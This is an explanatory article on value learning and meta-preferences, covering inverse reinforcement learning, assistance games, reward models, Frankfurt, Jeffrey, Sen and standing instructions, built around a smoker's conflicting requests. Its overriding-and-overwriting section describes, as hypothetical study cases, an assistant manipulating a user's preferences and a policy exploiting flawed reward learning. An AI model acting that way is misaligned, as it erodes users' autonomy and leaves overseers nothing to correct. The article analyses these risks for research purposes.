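# Meta-preferences and human overrides of learned reward functions

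## Learning what people want from what they do and say

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence such as their actions, choices, ratings and words, instead of being given a fixed goal in advance. It uses this evidence to form a learned reward function, which is its current estimate of how good each outcome is for the person, and acts on that estimate. This is harder than it sounds because people also have preferences about their own preferences, which researchers call meta-preferences. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. People can also step in when the system misreads them, by vetoing an action, correcting it or switching the machine off. How much this ability protects them depends on what the system can predict about them and how far it can influence them.

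People can easily misstate a goal when they write it down. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses chess as the easy case, where scoring a won position 1, a lost one −1 and every other position 0 fully specifies the player's goal. Nobody can write such a list for running a household. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and scores best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was writing about machines "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", an important qualification because a person who can interfere has a second chance to get the purpose right.

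### Agents, policies and rewards

In this field, an agent is anything that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program that plays Go, or a language model that picks the next word. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on its observations. A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the total reward over time as large as possible.

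In value learning, the agent isn't given the reward function, so it has to work with probabilities. Bayesian updating is the standard way to do this. The learner gives each candidate reward function a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well that candidate predicted what the person did. Suppose a household assistant starts with even odds on whether a new resident prefers coffee or tea, and assumes that people make their preferred drink nine mornings in ten. One morning she makes coffee. The probability of this was 0.9 if she prefers coffee and 0.1 if she prefers tea, so the odds move from 1:1 to 9:1, and the assistant now puts 90 percent on coffee. A second morning of coffee would bring the odds to 81:1. The size of these updates depends on the nine-in-ten assumption, which the assistant did not get from watching her.

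### Three ways of reading behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function it serves (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*). The method assumes that a person already pursues her own reward function optimally, or nearly so. Even under that generous assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and without it, behaviour alone does not determine what the person prefers.

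Hardly anyone acts optimally, so much later work assumes that people usually choose well and sometimes slip. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a common formula for the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of whatever the option leads to, the sum runs over all the options she had, and $\beta$ is how rational the learner assumes she is. If $\beta$ is zero, she picks at random and her choices carry no information. When $\beta$ is large, she almost always picks the best option, so each choice is strong evidence.

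Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two faults in inverse reinforcement learning as a way to build a helpful robot. The first, which is easy to repair, is that a robot that learns someone wants coffee in the morning could end up wanting coffee for itself instead of helping her get it. The second, more fundamental fault is that the robot learns by watching her make coffee efficiently, as if she were alone, when she could teach it better by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare supplies.

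Their alternative is the assistance game, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Its two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, given by a function that depends on the human's parameter $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. Each player sees what the other does, so the human has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot the reward function.

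In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that she favours staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, worth 0.02 less to her, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Her best choice is therefore to act slightly against her immediate preference, which shows that what people do in front of a learner depends on what they expect it to infer from their actions.

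For years, work on assistance games was limited to small problems, typically simple grid worlds with ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moves to an environment with about $10^{400}$ of them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, these algorithms achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best pair of policies would have obtained. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

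Reward models, which developers now use to train language models, learn from people's judgements of what a machine has done. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robotics tasks and Atari games and asked which they preferred. The reward model, a neural network, used the formula above with two options to learn to give higher total rewards to the clips people chose. A second network, the policy, trained alongside it to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. A reward model treats each rating as a noisy report of which of two outputs has the higher reward, and Christiano and colleagues built in a 10 percent chance that the rater answered at random.

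Systematic error is a bigger worry than random error. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Van Roy describes a policy that climbed the ladder and stayed at the top. The raters had favoured clips that led towards a good outcome, but the formula assumed that they were judging only what happened in the clip, so the reward model gave credit for the climb itself.

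Language models fit the same scheme. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that text generation supplies every part of a reinforcement learning problem except the reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the two joined together. Developers have to get the reward from data. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, list the current sources as expert demonstrations, preference judgements and outcomes that a program can verify, and they derive an explicit reward from the demonstrations alone. None of this guarantees that the data reflect a settled preference. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, notes that human preferences drift constantly with experience. He also cites a minority of economists who hold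 that preferences are very hard to measure because people have preferences over their own preferences, and adds that the training process does not reflect this view.

Jeon and colleagues extend the formula beyond demonstrations and ratings. A sentence is a choice among the things a person might have said. When a person presses an off button, she is also making a choice, because she could have left it alone, and the learner infers that she prefers the robot stopping there to whatever it was about to do. The learner can therefore treat an instruction or a shutdown as evidence of what she wants, using the same calculation as in the coffee example.

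### The smoker's two messages

A smoker tells her household assistant: "Never bring me cigarettes, even if I ask." A week later she asks for one. The earlier message is a standing instruction, which a person gives once and means to hold later, including at times when she asks for the opposite. The assistant could draw any of these conclusions:

- The request is her true preference. She wants the cigarette, and the instruction was a passing resolution, or the sort of thing people feel they ought to say about smoking.
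- The instruction is her true preference. The request comes from the craving that she foresaw, and fetching the cigarette would fail her.
- Both are true preferences. She wants the cigarette and wants not to give in to wanting it, and the assistant needs some way to weigh one against the other.
- Her preference has changed. The instruction was right last week, and since then she has thought again.

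The formula offers little help. Suppose each message is a choice between the same two outcomes, cigarette and no cigarette, and the learner trusts both messages equally. If $d$ is the reward of the cigarette minus the reward of going without, the request has probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$ and the instruction has probability $1/(1+e^{\beta d})$. The product of the two is largest when $d = 0$, so the reward function that best fits the evidence is that of someone who does not care whether she smokes. Hardly anyone who heard her would conclude that. A designer can avoid this result by trusting one message more than the other, by allowing the smoker more than one layer of preference, or by letting her reward function change during the week. Each repair amounts to picking an item from the list, and the formula gives no basis for choosing among them.

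Siding with the request has a long tradition. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from stated preferences, which they report. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, find weaknesses in both, since people choose with limited time and knowledge, and they may answer questions dishonestly or be swayed by the wording. Recommender systems mostly rely on behaviour, because ratings were worse at predicting what users would do. But predictive accuracy is the wrong test for the smoker. A system could predict perfectly that she will ask for a cigarette, but she already predicted that herself when she gave the instruction.

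The assistance game does not clearly do better, even though it centres on the human's reward function. It assumes that the human knows that function and acts to maximise it, which describes an addict poorly. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online essay, argues that an AI system that makes this false assumption could take either the revealed or the stated preferences as the true ones, and that nothing in the design of CIRL seems to favour either.

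Perhaps, then, the assistant should accept both. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people hold several layers of preference at once, and that methods which collapse them into a single objective favour whatever is easiest to observe or optimise. In the smoker's house that is likely to be the request, which is concrete and recurs. The assistant can see immediately whether the cigarette satisfied it, but it is much harder to observe whether she is glad a year later.

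People may also change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. They think it may be unclear whether the assistant should respect her original preference or her autonomy when she makes the later request. The assistance game in its original form cannot represent this change, because $\theta$ stays fixed throughout.

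All four conclusions treat the instruction as evidence of what the smoker wants. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) casts some doubt on this by remarking that a mandate is more than an inferred preference. The smoker may have been deciding the matter, rather than giving the assistant information to weigh against later information.

### Override and overwriting

Suppose the assistant follows the instruction and refuses to bring the cigarette. The smoker tells it to do it anyway, or she unplugs it and goes to the shop. Either response is an override, a human act (a veto, a correction, a shutdown) meant to replace the action that scores highest under the learned reward function.

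An AI system can also change or displace a person's preferences, which is called overwriting. This would happen if the assistant spent the week playing down the risks of smoking until she sincerely withdrew her instruction. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Alice's story, her assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health brings higher satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her and she ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who gave the original instruction might have found that outcome horrifying. Overwriting can also be unintended. Franklin and colleagues describe how a recommender system that steers users towards more clicks can gradually change what they like, since behaviour and preferences shape each other.

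An observer who sees only the last evening, when the smoker asks and the assistant fetches, cannot tell whether she overrode the assistant or it had already overwritten her preferences. Overriding and overwriting also affect each other. In a model called the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of a person's reward function can have reason to keep its off switch working, because an override is evidence about what the person wants. But a learner can come to predict the evidence it learns from, and a person whose preferences it has overwritten may see nothing to correct.

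Even without any manipulation, the assistant can't resolve the conflict by letting the human decide, because the same human gave both orders and the earlier one told it to ignore the later one. Designers still need to know which of a person's conflicting preferences should count, and whether her power to correct the learner means they can leave that choice to her. Wiener worried about machines that nobody could interfere with effectively. The smoker can interfere with her assistant whenever she likes, but it is still not obvious what it should do when she asks for the cigarette.

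## What a meta-preference is

The smoker's earlier instruction about her request for a cigarette expresses a meta-preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences, or about how they are formed, weighed or acted on. Philosophers and economists studied the idea long before anyone wanted machines to take account of it, and they defined it in several ways that don't quite match.

### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

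Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" compares two drug addicts. Both have conflicting first-order desires, meaning desires about the drug itself: each wants to take it and also wants not to. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the unwilling addict wants her desire not to take the drug to be the one that moves her to act. The other addict has the same conflict but no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. A wanton needn't be stupid or impulsive, and this one may reason carefully about how to get the drug without caring whether he is the sort of person who wants it.

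Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to determine what one does. He calls the latter a second-order volition. Lecture notes from MIT describe someone who wishes he wanted to give all his money to charity, because having that desire would show him to be an excellent person, but who would think it terrible if he actually gave the money away. An assistant that mistook his wish for a second-order volition would give away money he wants to keep. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College course page, Frankfurt says that a person exercises free will by bringing her will into line with her second-order volitions. The unwilling addict who takes the drug is unfree because she acts on a will she doesn't want to have.

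Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a formal treatment in "Preference among Preferences", a paper in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). His approach lets a preference appear as one of the things that a person ranks. Write $S$ for smoking, $A$ for abstaining, and $\succ$ for strict preference. The smoker's first-order preference is $S \succ A$, and her meta-preference is

$$(A \succ S) \succ (S \succ A)$$

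In words, she would rather prefer abstaining than prefer smoking. This is consistent with her current preference for smoking, because she holds only $S \succ A$ and would like to hold $A \succ S$ instead. A contradiction would require her to hold both at once, which Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* treats as ruled out by the meaning of strict preference.

Amartya Sen developed a similar idea in economics. His *Rational Fools* (1977) criticises the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act, which leaves no room for acting out of commitment to a principle. Economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to describe his interests, his welfare, what he thinks should happen and what he actually chooses. Sen writes that someone with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*,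 2006). He wanted a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of preference orderings.

A metaranking can express more than a wish to quit. Suppose the smoker can have a cigarette, nicotine gum or neither, and currently prefers them in that order. She would most like to rank having neither first, gum second and the cigarette last. Her second choice would be to rank gum first, having neither second and the cigarette last. An assistant that knew this would know that she would count coming to prefer gum to cigarettes as progress, even if she still preferred gum to having neither.

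None of this settles what it means to "have" the better preference. Ji (2024), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, takes it to mean behaving as if one had it. On this reading, a killer who decides not to kill is already behaving as he would prefer to, even if he goes on wishing that he didn't feel the urge. Ji calls that further wish a second-order desire and leaves it aside. To study second-order preferences alone, the model describes a person who cares about the act of choosing and not at all about what she gets. The value to her of choosing option $x$ from a menu $A$ is

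$$V(x, A) = v(x) - v(r(A))$$

Here $v$ scores the options by the ranking she thinks she ought to have, and $r(A)$ is the option on the menu against which she measures herself. Suppose an alcoholic's $v$ is 1 for coffee and 0 for beer. If she measures herself against the best option, choosing coffee is worth 0 and choosing beer −1, so she can feel guilt but never pride. If she measures herself against the worst, coffee is worth 1 and beer 0, so she can feel pride but never guilt. Either way, she thinks she should choose coffee, but whether she thinks it is good to face the choice at all depends on which option she measures herself against. This is how Ji's model leads to preferences over menus.

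### Unendorsed factors and decision desiderata

Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen were describing people, while Stuart Armstrong, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, wanted categories that a value learner could use. He starts from the preferences people reveal in their behaviour and adds two kinds of meta-preference. The first is an unendorsed factor, which is anything that can cause a person to reach a particular decision but that she would rather not have, such as a prejudice or a bias that comes from worry. The second is a decision desideratum, which is a property that her decision-making lacks and she wants it to have, such as consistency over short periods.

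A person can have a meta-preference against a preference she doesn't know she has. Frankfurt's unwilling addict feels the desire she objects to, but Armstrong notes that people who don't want to be prejudiced often don't realise that they are. A manager who doesn't want to be prejudiced may mark down job applicants for their accents without noticing. If a learner asked what she would like to change about her decisions, she wouldn't mention this prejudice.

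The categories overlap, as Armstrong accepts. A smoker who resolves on Monday to quit but buys a packet on Friday is less consistent than she wants to be. The passing of four days has also influenced her decision in a way she doesn't endorse. It seems to matter little which category her case is put in.

Some unendorsed factors exist only in the learner's model. Human choices often don't fit any reward function, so a learner designed to find one has to add made-up factors to account for choices it can't otherwise explain. Armstrong's joke example is a theory in which the position of Venus affects how much someone likes cigarettes. The person would reject that factor as soon as she heard of it. Asking people what they endorse can therefore reveal errors in the learner's model as well as habits they want to lose.

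### The pie and the cake

Armstrong thinks there are sensible preferences at a third level, and he argues for this with two examples about dessert. The first is an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple pie or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. A few minutes later she comes back and says there is also cherry pie. "In that case," he says, "I'll have the blueberry." Many people would not want to decide this way. They have a meta-preference that their choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third option they turn down.

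The second dessert is a cake. A polite diner, anxious not to seem greedy, takes the second-largest slice. Say the slices weigh 120, 100 and 80 grams. She takes the 100-gram slice, but if another guest had already taken the largest, she would have taken the 80-gram one. Her choices have the same form as Morgenbesser's:

| | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Morgenbesser | Apple or blueberry: takes apple | Cherry as well: takes blueberry |
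| Polite diner | 100 g or 80 g: takes 80 g | 120 g as well: takes 100 g |

Both break contraction consistency, the rule that anyone who picks an option from a larger menu should also pick it from a smaller menu that still contains it. Morgenbesser picks blueberry out of three pies but not out of two, and the diner does the same with the 100-gram slice.

The diner may well share the general wish not to choose like Morgenbesser. A learner that enforced this wish would override her polite choice of slice. Armstrong's solution is a meta-meta-preference that supports her original choice over the general rule. He allows only one further level, because with unlimited levels the process might never reach an answer.

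The diner may not need a third level. "The 100-gram slice, with a bigger one left for somebody else" and "the 100-gram slice, the biggest on the plate" are arguably different options, and if the learner lists them separately, her choices are consistent. But the same method would make Morgenbesser's choices consistent too, since he could simply like blueberry pie better when there is cherry pie to refuse. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* sets two requirements that conflict here. An account of choice should keep the consistency rules plausible, and it should leave people able to break them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mention another repair, which applies the rule only where the new option gives the person no information about the old ones. The offer of cherry pie might be informative if it meant that the kitchen had just baked a fresh batch of pies. But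 according to the *Notes*, it may be hard to identify such cases without relying on criteria much like the rule itself.

The pattern of choices therefore can't distinguish Morgenbesser's joke from the diner's good manners. They differ because the diner has a reason she would stand by if questioned, while Morgenbesser, as far as the story goes, has none. A learner could store her reason as a third-level preference or as a finer description of the slices, but either way the learner would first have to find out that she endorses that reason.

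### What "wants to quit" can mean

Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, doubts that preferences, even first-order ones, are definite things that a person either has or lacks. He regards them as patterns that we use to predict and talk about people. For example, "the smoker wants to quit" might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking if someone offered it. It might instead mean that she has certain emotions and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit. Or it might mean that, if she were training a superhuman AI system, she would try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking as one of her real preferences.

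Steiner thinks these share a pattern but not an essence, and a smoker could show one without another. One smoker talks about quitting every morning, with real shame, but refuses the pill, perhaps because she wants to quit by her own effort or perhaps because her wish to quit goes no further than talk. Another never mentions quitting but would take the pill at once. A third enjoys smoking and doesn't want the pill, but she would edit the code because she doesn't want a powerful machine arranging her life around a supply of cigarettes. A fourth might gladly take the pill but leave the code alone, because she thinks a craving counts for as long as she has it.

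A learner that relied on only one of these signs would misread some of these people. Talk is the easiest to observe, but it would mislead the learner about the man who wished he wanted to give his money to charity, since he might speak movingly about generosity and refuse any pill that made him generous. The instruction "Never bring me cigarettes, even if I ask" is closest to editing the code. The smoker who gives it tells a machine how to treat her desire, but not whether she hopes to lose it. She could be content to walk to the shop for cigarettes herself.

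### What a meta-preference is not

Many smokers want to lose the craving because smoking is bad for them. Suppose a shop began to sell a harmless cigarette. One smoker would happily smoke it, because he wanted to lose the craving only to stay healthy. Another would still want to lose the craving, because she hates being controlled by it. Both wishes are about a preference, but the first is instrumental, and a learner that already knows he wants to stay healthy learns nothing new from it. From the second, the learner can tell that it shouldn't fetch her the harmless cigarettes. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) examines situations where the basis of a person's choices, including her preferences, affects how other people choose, so that she can benefit from having a different preference. For example, an employee might wish that he loved his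 firm's products only because his boss promotes people who do, and he would lose that wish if the boss left.

Expecting to have a preference is different from wanting to have it. Armstrong mentions young people who don't want to have the preferences they should expect to have in old age. Similarly, someone who says "By Friday I'll want a cigarette" is making a prediction that can be checked on Friday, whether or not they welcome the craving.

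Some tastes vary with circumstances. A person can like coffee at breakfast and tea in the evening without having any view about her own tastes, and an ordinary reward function can represent her if it takes the time of day into account. But wanting to be free to follow one's tastes as they change is a meta-preference, and probably a common one. An assistant that predicted a person's tastes perfectly and chose her meals for the coming year could frustrate that meta-preference even if it served her the right dish every night.

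People also care about how a result comes about. A climber who wants to reach the summit on foot rather than by helicopter has a preference about the route, not about her preferences. A preference about how a result comes about is a meta-preference when the result is itself a preference. The smoker, for example, might want to lose her craving and still object strongly if her assistant made it fade by manipulating her, because she also cares how her preferences are formed.

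A preference's level is also separate from its depth or importance. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values, and places higher-order preferences in the identity layer, below values such as security and benevolence. But a value can be abstract and lifelong and still be first-order. For example, wanting other people to be safe is a first-order preference, while wanting to care more about their safety than one does is a meta-preference.

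### The believer and the open-minded

A religious believer wants never to doubt, so he avoids certain sceptical arguments, although he is sure that his deity would protect him from doubt if he looked into them. His wish is about a belief, but it is also partly a meta-preference, because much of what he wants, such as praying, fasting and raising his children in the religion, depends on his faith. In wanting to keep sceptical arguments out, he is partly expressing a wish about how his preferences are formed. A woman who wants to go on believing that her late father was honest has no such meta-preference if learning otherwise would change nothing else she wants. A learner would have to respect her wish as a preference about a belief.

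The believer also raises a harder problem. He says no when asked whether he wants to doubt his deity, but yes when asked whether he wants to learn the truth. If his faith is mistaken, the two questions amount to the same thing and his answers conflict. The natural check is to ask whether he would still wish to avoid doubt if he knew the facts, but he has asked everyone not to tell him the facts.

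Many meta-preferences are conditional. Someone may want to believe X if the argument for it is good, or want to give up a political cause if it led to disaster. Some people want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but would want to drop it if most of their friends did. When the belief shapes what the person wants, these wishes fit the definition because they are preferences about how one's preferences should change. The coffee drinker's tastes also depend on circumstances, but those circumstances determine which drink she wants, not which beliefs and preferences she wants to have. Whether the condition is stated is often only a matter of phrasing. "I want to be generous" may be short for "I want to be generous as long as it does people good".

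Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish preferences that change because a person learns something from preferences that change fundamentally. A would-be author who finds that someone has already written her book may stop wanting to write it, although what she cares about hasn't changed. When a child who wanted to be a firefighter grows up to prefer tax accountancy, new information may not explain the change. The condition "if the argument were good" permits the first sort of change and doesn't address the second. Even for the first, an argument can convince a person without being good, so a learner that treats her being convinced as proof that the condition was met could change her mind and wrongly classify the change as permitted. The smoker's "even if I ask" rules out her request as a ground for bringing the cigarettes, but it doesn't cover the case in which she has thought the matter over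 and changed her view.

### Is it only one more preference?

Even if the smoker does have a meta-preference against her craving, it takes an argument to show that the meta-preference should count for more. Gary Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt in 1975. He argued that second-order desires are themselves just desires, so including them adds more desires to the conflict without giving any of them special standing. Steiner also describes meta-preferences as simply a subset of preferences. Armstrong's model does let higher-order preferences overrule lower ones, but he presents this as an assumption, made because it isn't clear how to weigh one level against another. He also sees a drawback, since a wish to stop procrastinating shouldn't take priority if it would stifle someone's imagination.

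Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, suggests that our sympathy for the unwilling addict has little to do with her second-order desire. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In a reversed case, heroin disgusts her and she wishes it didn't, because she wants to fit in with friends who use it. People tend to count the disgust as part of her true self, even though she rejects it. In a third case, Sandra is a student who stays up at night reading about one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to concentrate on another. Most people identify her true self with her unreflective attraction to the first subject. Knobe reports these patterns without figures, and a judgement about someone's true self isn't a judgement about which of her desires an assistant should serve. Still,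 it seems obvious to many people that the smoker's instruction should override her request, and they may be reacting to the fact that smoking is bad for her.

A tougher objection is that a rational smoker couldn't have this meta-preference. If she prefers smoking to abstaining, then a preference that leads her to smoke gets her what she prefers, so she should be glad to have it by her own standards. This follows only if she cares about her preferences solely for the outcomes they produce. The smoker who would turn down harmless cigarettes is a counterexample, unless it is irrational to care about what kind of person one is.

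One reply to Watson is that some preferences belong to a person in a way that others don't. In welfare economics, *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues for distinguishing the preferences that people identify with from those they don't. Addicts often talk about their preferences this way. But if identifying with a preference means preferring to have it, the reply still doesn't answer Watson's question of why that higher-order preference has authority.

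A better, more modest reply is that a meta-preference should count in decisions about the things it concerns. Offering the smoker a course of treatment, or showing her fewer pictures of people smoking, would affect what she wants. When an assistant considers doing either, her view on what she should want is directly relevant, and her craving for a cigarette matters very little. The craving matters far more than that view when the only thing at stake is whether she would enjoy a cigarette tonight. This doesn't settle the hardest case, Frankfurt's unwilling addict, whose preference about which desire should move her tonight competes with her craving over the same act.

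Even someone who agrees entirely with Watson can't return to the simple calculation that concluded the smoker was indifferent to smoking, because it treated both of her messages as judgments about cigarettes. Her instruction may have no more authority than her craving, but it is a judgment about how to treat the craving. A learner that records it as a mild dislike of cigarettes has recorded the wrong preference.

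## Standing instructions not to be given something

In the smoker's instruction, "Never bring me cigarettes" rules out an act, and "even if I ask" covers a request she hasn't made yet. People often give instructions like this when they expect to want something later and want someone else to keep it from them. A man on a diet asks his wife to hide the biscuits and not tell him where they are. Gamblers ask casinos to turn them away at the door, and a pregnant woman may tell her midwife to refuse her an epidural even if she demands one.

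### Evidence, constraint or authority

How the assistant interprets the smoker's instruction matters mainly once she asks for a cigarette. It can treat the instruction as evidence about her reward function, as a constraint on its own policy, or as a transfer of authority from her later self to her earlier one.

Suppose the assistant treats the instruction as evidence. It starts with even odds on whether she is better off with cigarettes or without them, and it assumes that what she says is right nine times in ten. The instruction moves the odds to 9:1 against cigarettes. Her first request brings them back to even, and her second makes them 9:1 in favour, so she can get a cigarette by asking twice. A better learner would notice that she predicted the request. If a craving would make her ask whether or not cigarettes were good for her, her requests aren't evidence either way, and the odds should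 stay at 9:1 against however often she asks. Repeated requests would then no longer work, but the instruction would still be only one piece of evidence among many. If the assistant noticed that she sleeps better on days when she has smoked, it might bring her a cigarette without being asked.

A constraint removes the act from the assistant's policy, whatever the assistant believes about her reward function. Even if it were 99 percent sure that she would be happier with a cigarette, it would not fetch one. This protects her from the assistant's mistakes about what she wants, but the assistant may follow the constraint too literally. If it is forbidden to bring her cigarettes, for example, it could still tell her that there is a packet in her coat. A constraint also doesn't settle who can lift it, and it has no effect if any later message from her can do so.

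On the authority reading, the smoker's instruction concerns who can lift it. On Monday she decides whose word will count on Friday, and she gives her Monday self the final say. Her request on Friday then has no authority, like a cheque signed by a former treasurer. But nobody can consult her Monday self on Friday. That self can't hear new facts or admit that she was wrong, so in practice the authority passes to whoever interprets her words, in this case the assistant.

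Someone who says "never, even if I ask" probably means it partly as evidence of what they want and partly as a constraint, without having thought about the difference. A designer has to consider the difference, because a system that stores the instruction as evidence will override it given enough contrary evidence, while one that stores it as a constraint will keep following it long after it has become pointless.

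### Instructions and descriptions

The smoker could instead have said, "Cigarettes make me miserable." *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares these two ways of talking to a machine. An instruction names an action to take in certain situations, which gives the listener part of a policy. A description gives information about the reward function. In the paper's example of a guide teaching tourists to forage for mushrooms, "Take the spotted red one" is an instruction, and "blue mushrooms are worth −2" is a description.

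Which one helps more depends on how many choices the listener will make with no further guidance. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, $H$, and they assume that a helpful speaker picks the message $m$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(m) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(m)$$

Here $U_{\text{now}}$ is the reward the listener can expect from the mushroom patch in front of him, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over the patches he might come to later. With a horizon of 1, only the present patch matters, and the guide can't do better than naming the best mushroom in it. With a horizon of 10, nine tenths of the weight falls on later patches. If the mushroom she named doesn't grow there, a listener who takes her literally has to pick at random, but knowing what each colour is worth would still help him.

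People behave roughly as the formula predicts. In an online experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists, choosing one message per tourist from drop-down menus. Some tourists would visit only the patch the participant could see, and others would go on to one or three unseen ones. Participants favoured instructions for the first group and descriptions for the second. Sumers and colleagues then tested programs that learned from these messages. A program that inferred both the participant's horizon and reward function earned an average of 0.94 on later patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the messages literally.

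According to this theory, the smoker should have given a description instead of an instruction, because "never" is the longest possible horizon. Worse, a listener that infers the horizon from the form of the message would assume her instruction was about the present occasion and apply it cautiously to other occasions. But the theory assumes that the speaker knows the true rewards, that these don't change, and that she sends only one message. The smoker expects to send a second message that contradicts her first. A description would do little to protect her from the second message, because it would leave the assistant with more to weigh than an instruction does. The assistant would weigh "cigarettes make me miserable" against "I need a cigarette now" and might find the more immediate complaint more convincing.

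Sumers and colleagues allow for a case like hers. They remark that following instructions may be best when preferences are non-Markovian, meaning that what a person wants done depends on how she got into a situation as well as on the situation itself. If two smokers have the same craving on the same Friday night, but only one gave the instruction on Monday, an assistant should treat them differently. A reward function that depends only on Friday's facts would score the assistant's actions the same way for both.

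Descriptions still have the advantage of covering more cases. An instruction about cigarettes doesn't apply to cigars or a vape. The smoker would do best to give both, by telling the assistant that she is trying to quit nicotine and so it should never bring her cigarettes, even if she asks. The assistant can then infer from the description that she wouldn't want the vape either, and it knows from the instruction to refuse if she asks for cigarettes.

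### What an offer costs when she turns it down

So far the instruction has looked like insurance against giving in. It is also useful to someone who would never have given in, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, can explain. They describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning and craves a hamburger at noon. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or she can go to an ordinary one and resist. In their model she first chooses a menu and later chooses a dish from it, and the value to her of a menu $A$ is

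$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The function $u$ measures how good an option is for her when nothing else is available, and $v$ measures how much it tempts her. At lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest $u + v$, a compromise between her considered view and her craving. The last term subtracts the $v$ of the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she picks it.

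Suppose that going without a cigarette has $u = 10$ and $v = 0$ for the smoker, and that a cigarette has $u = 4$ and $v = 5$.

| Menu | What she does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarette available | Goes without | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| Both available | Goes without | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| Only a cigarette available | Smokes | 4 + 5 − 5 = 4 |

With both available she resists, because going without scores 10 and the cigarette scores 9. But the offer has still lowered her score by 5, and smoking would have lowered it by only 1 more. She resists any craving below 6, and the offer then lowers her score by the strength of the craving. Above 6 she smokes, and the loss stays at 6. Resisting a craving of 5.9 therefore leaves her only 0.1 better off than smoking would.

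A learner that observed only whether she smokes would miss this loss. It would see her decline a cigarette every evening and correctly infer that she prefers to go without, but it would wrongly infer that offering her one does no harm. Gul and Pesendorfer also show that the wish for commitment and the strength to resist can vary independently, so a long record of refusals isn't evidence that she can do without the instruction. The loss shows up only in her choices between menus, and giving the standing instruction is one of those choices.

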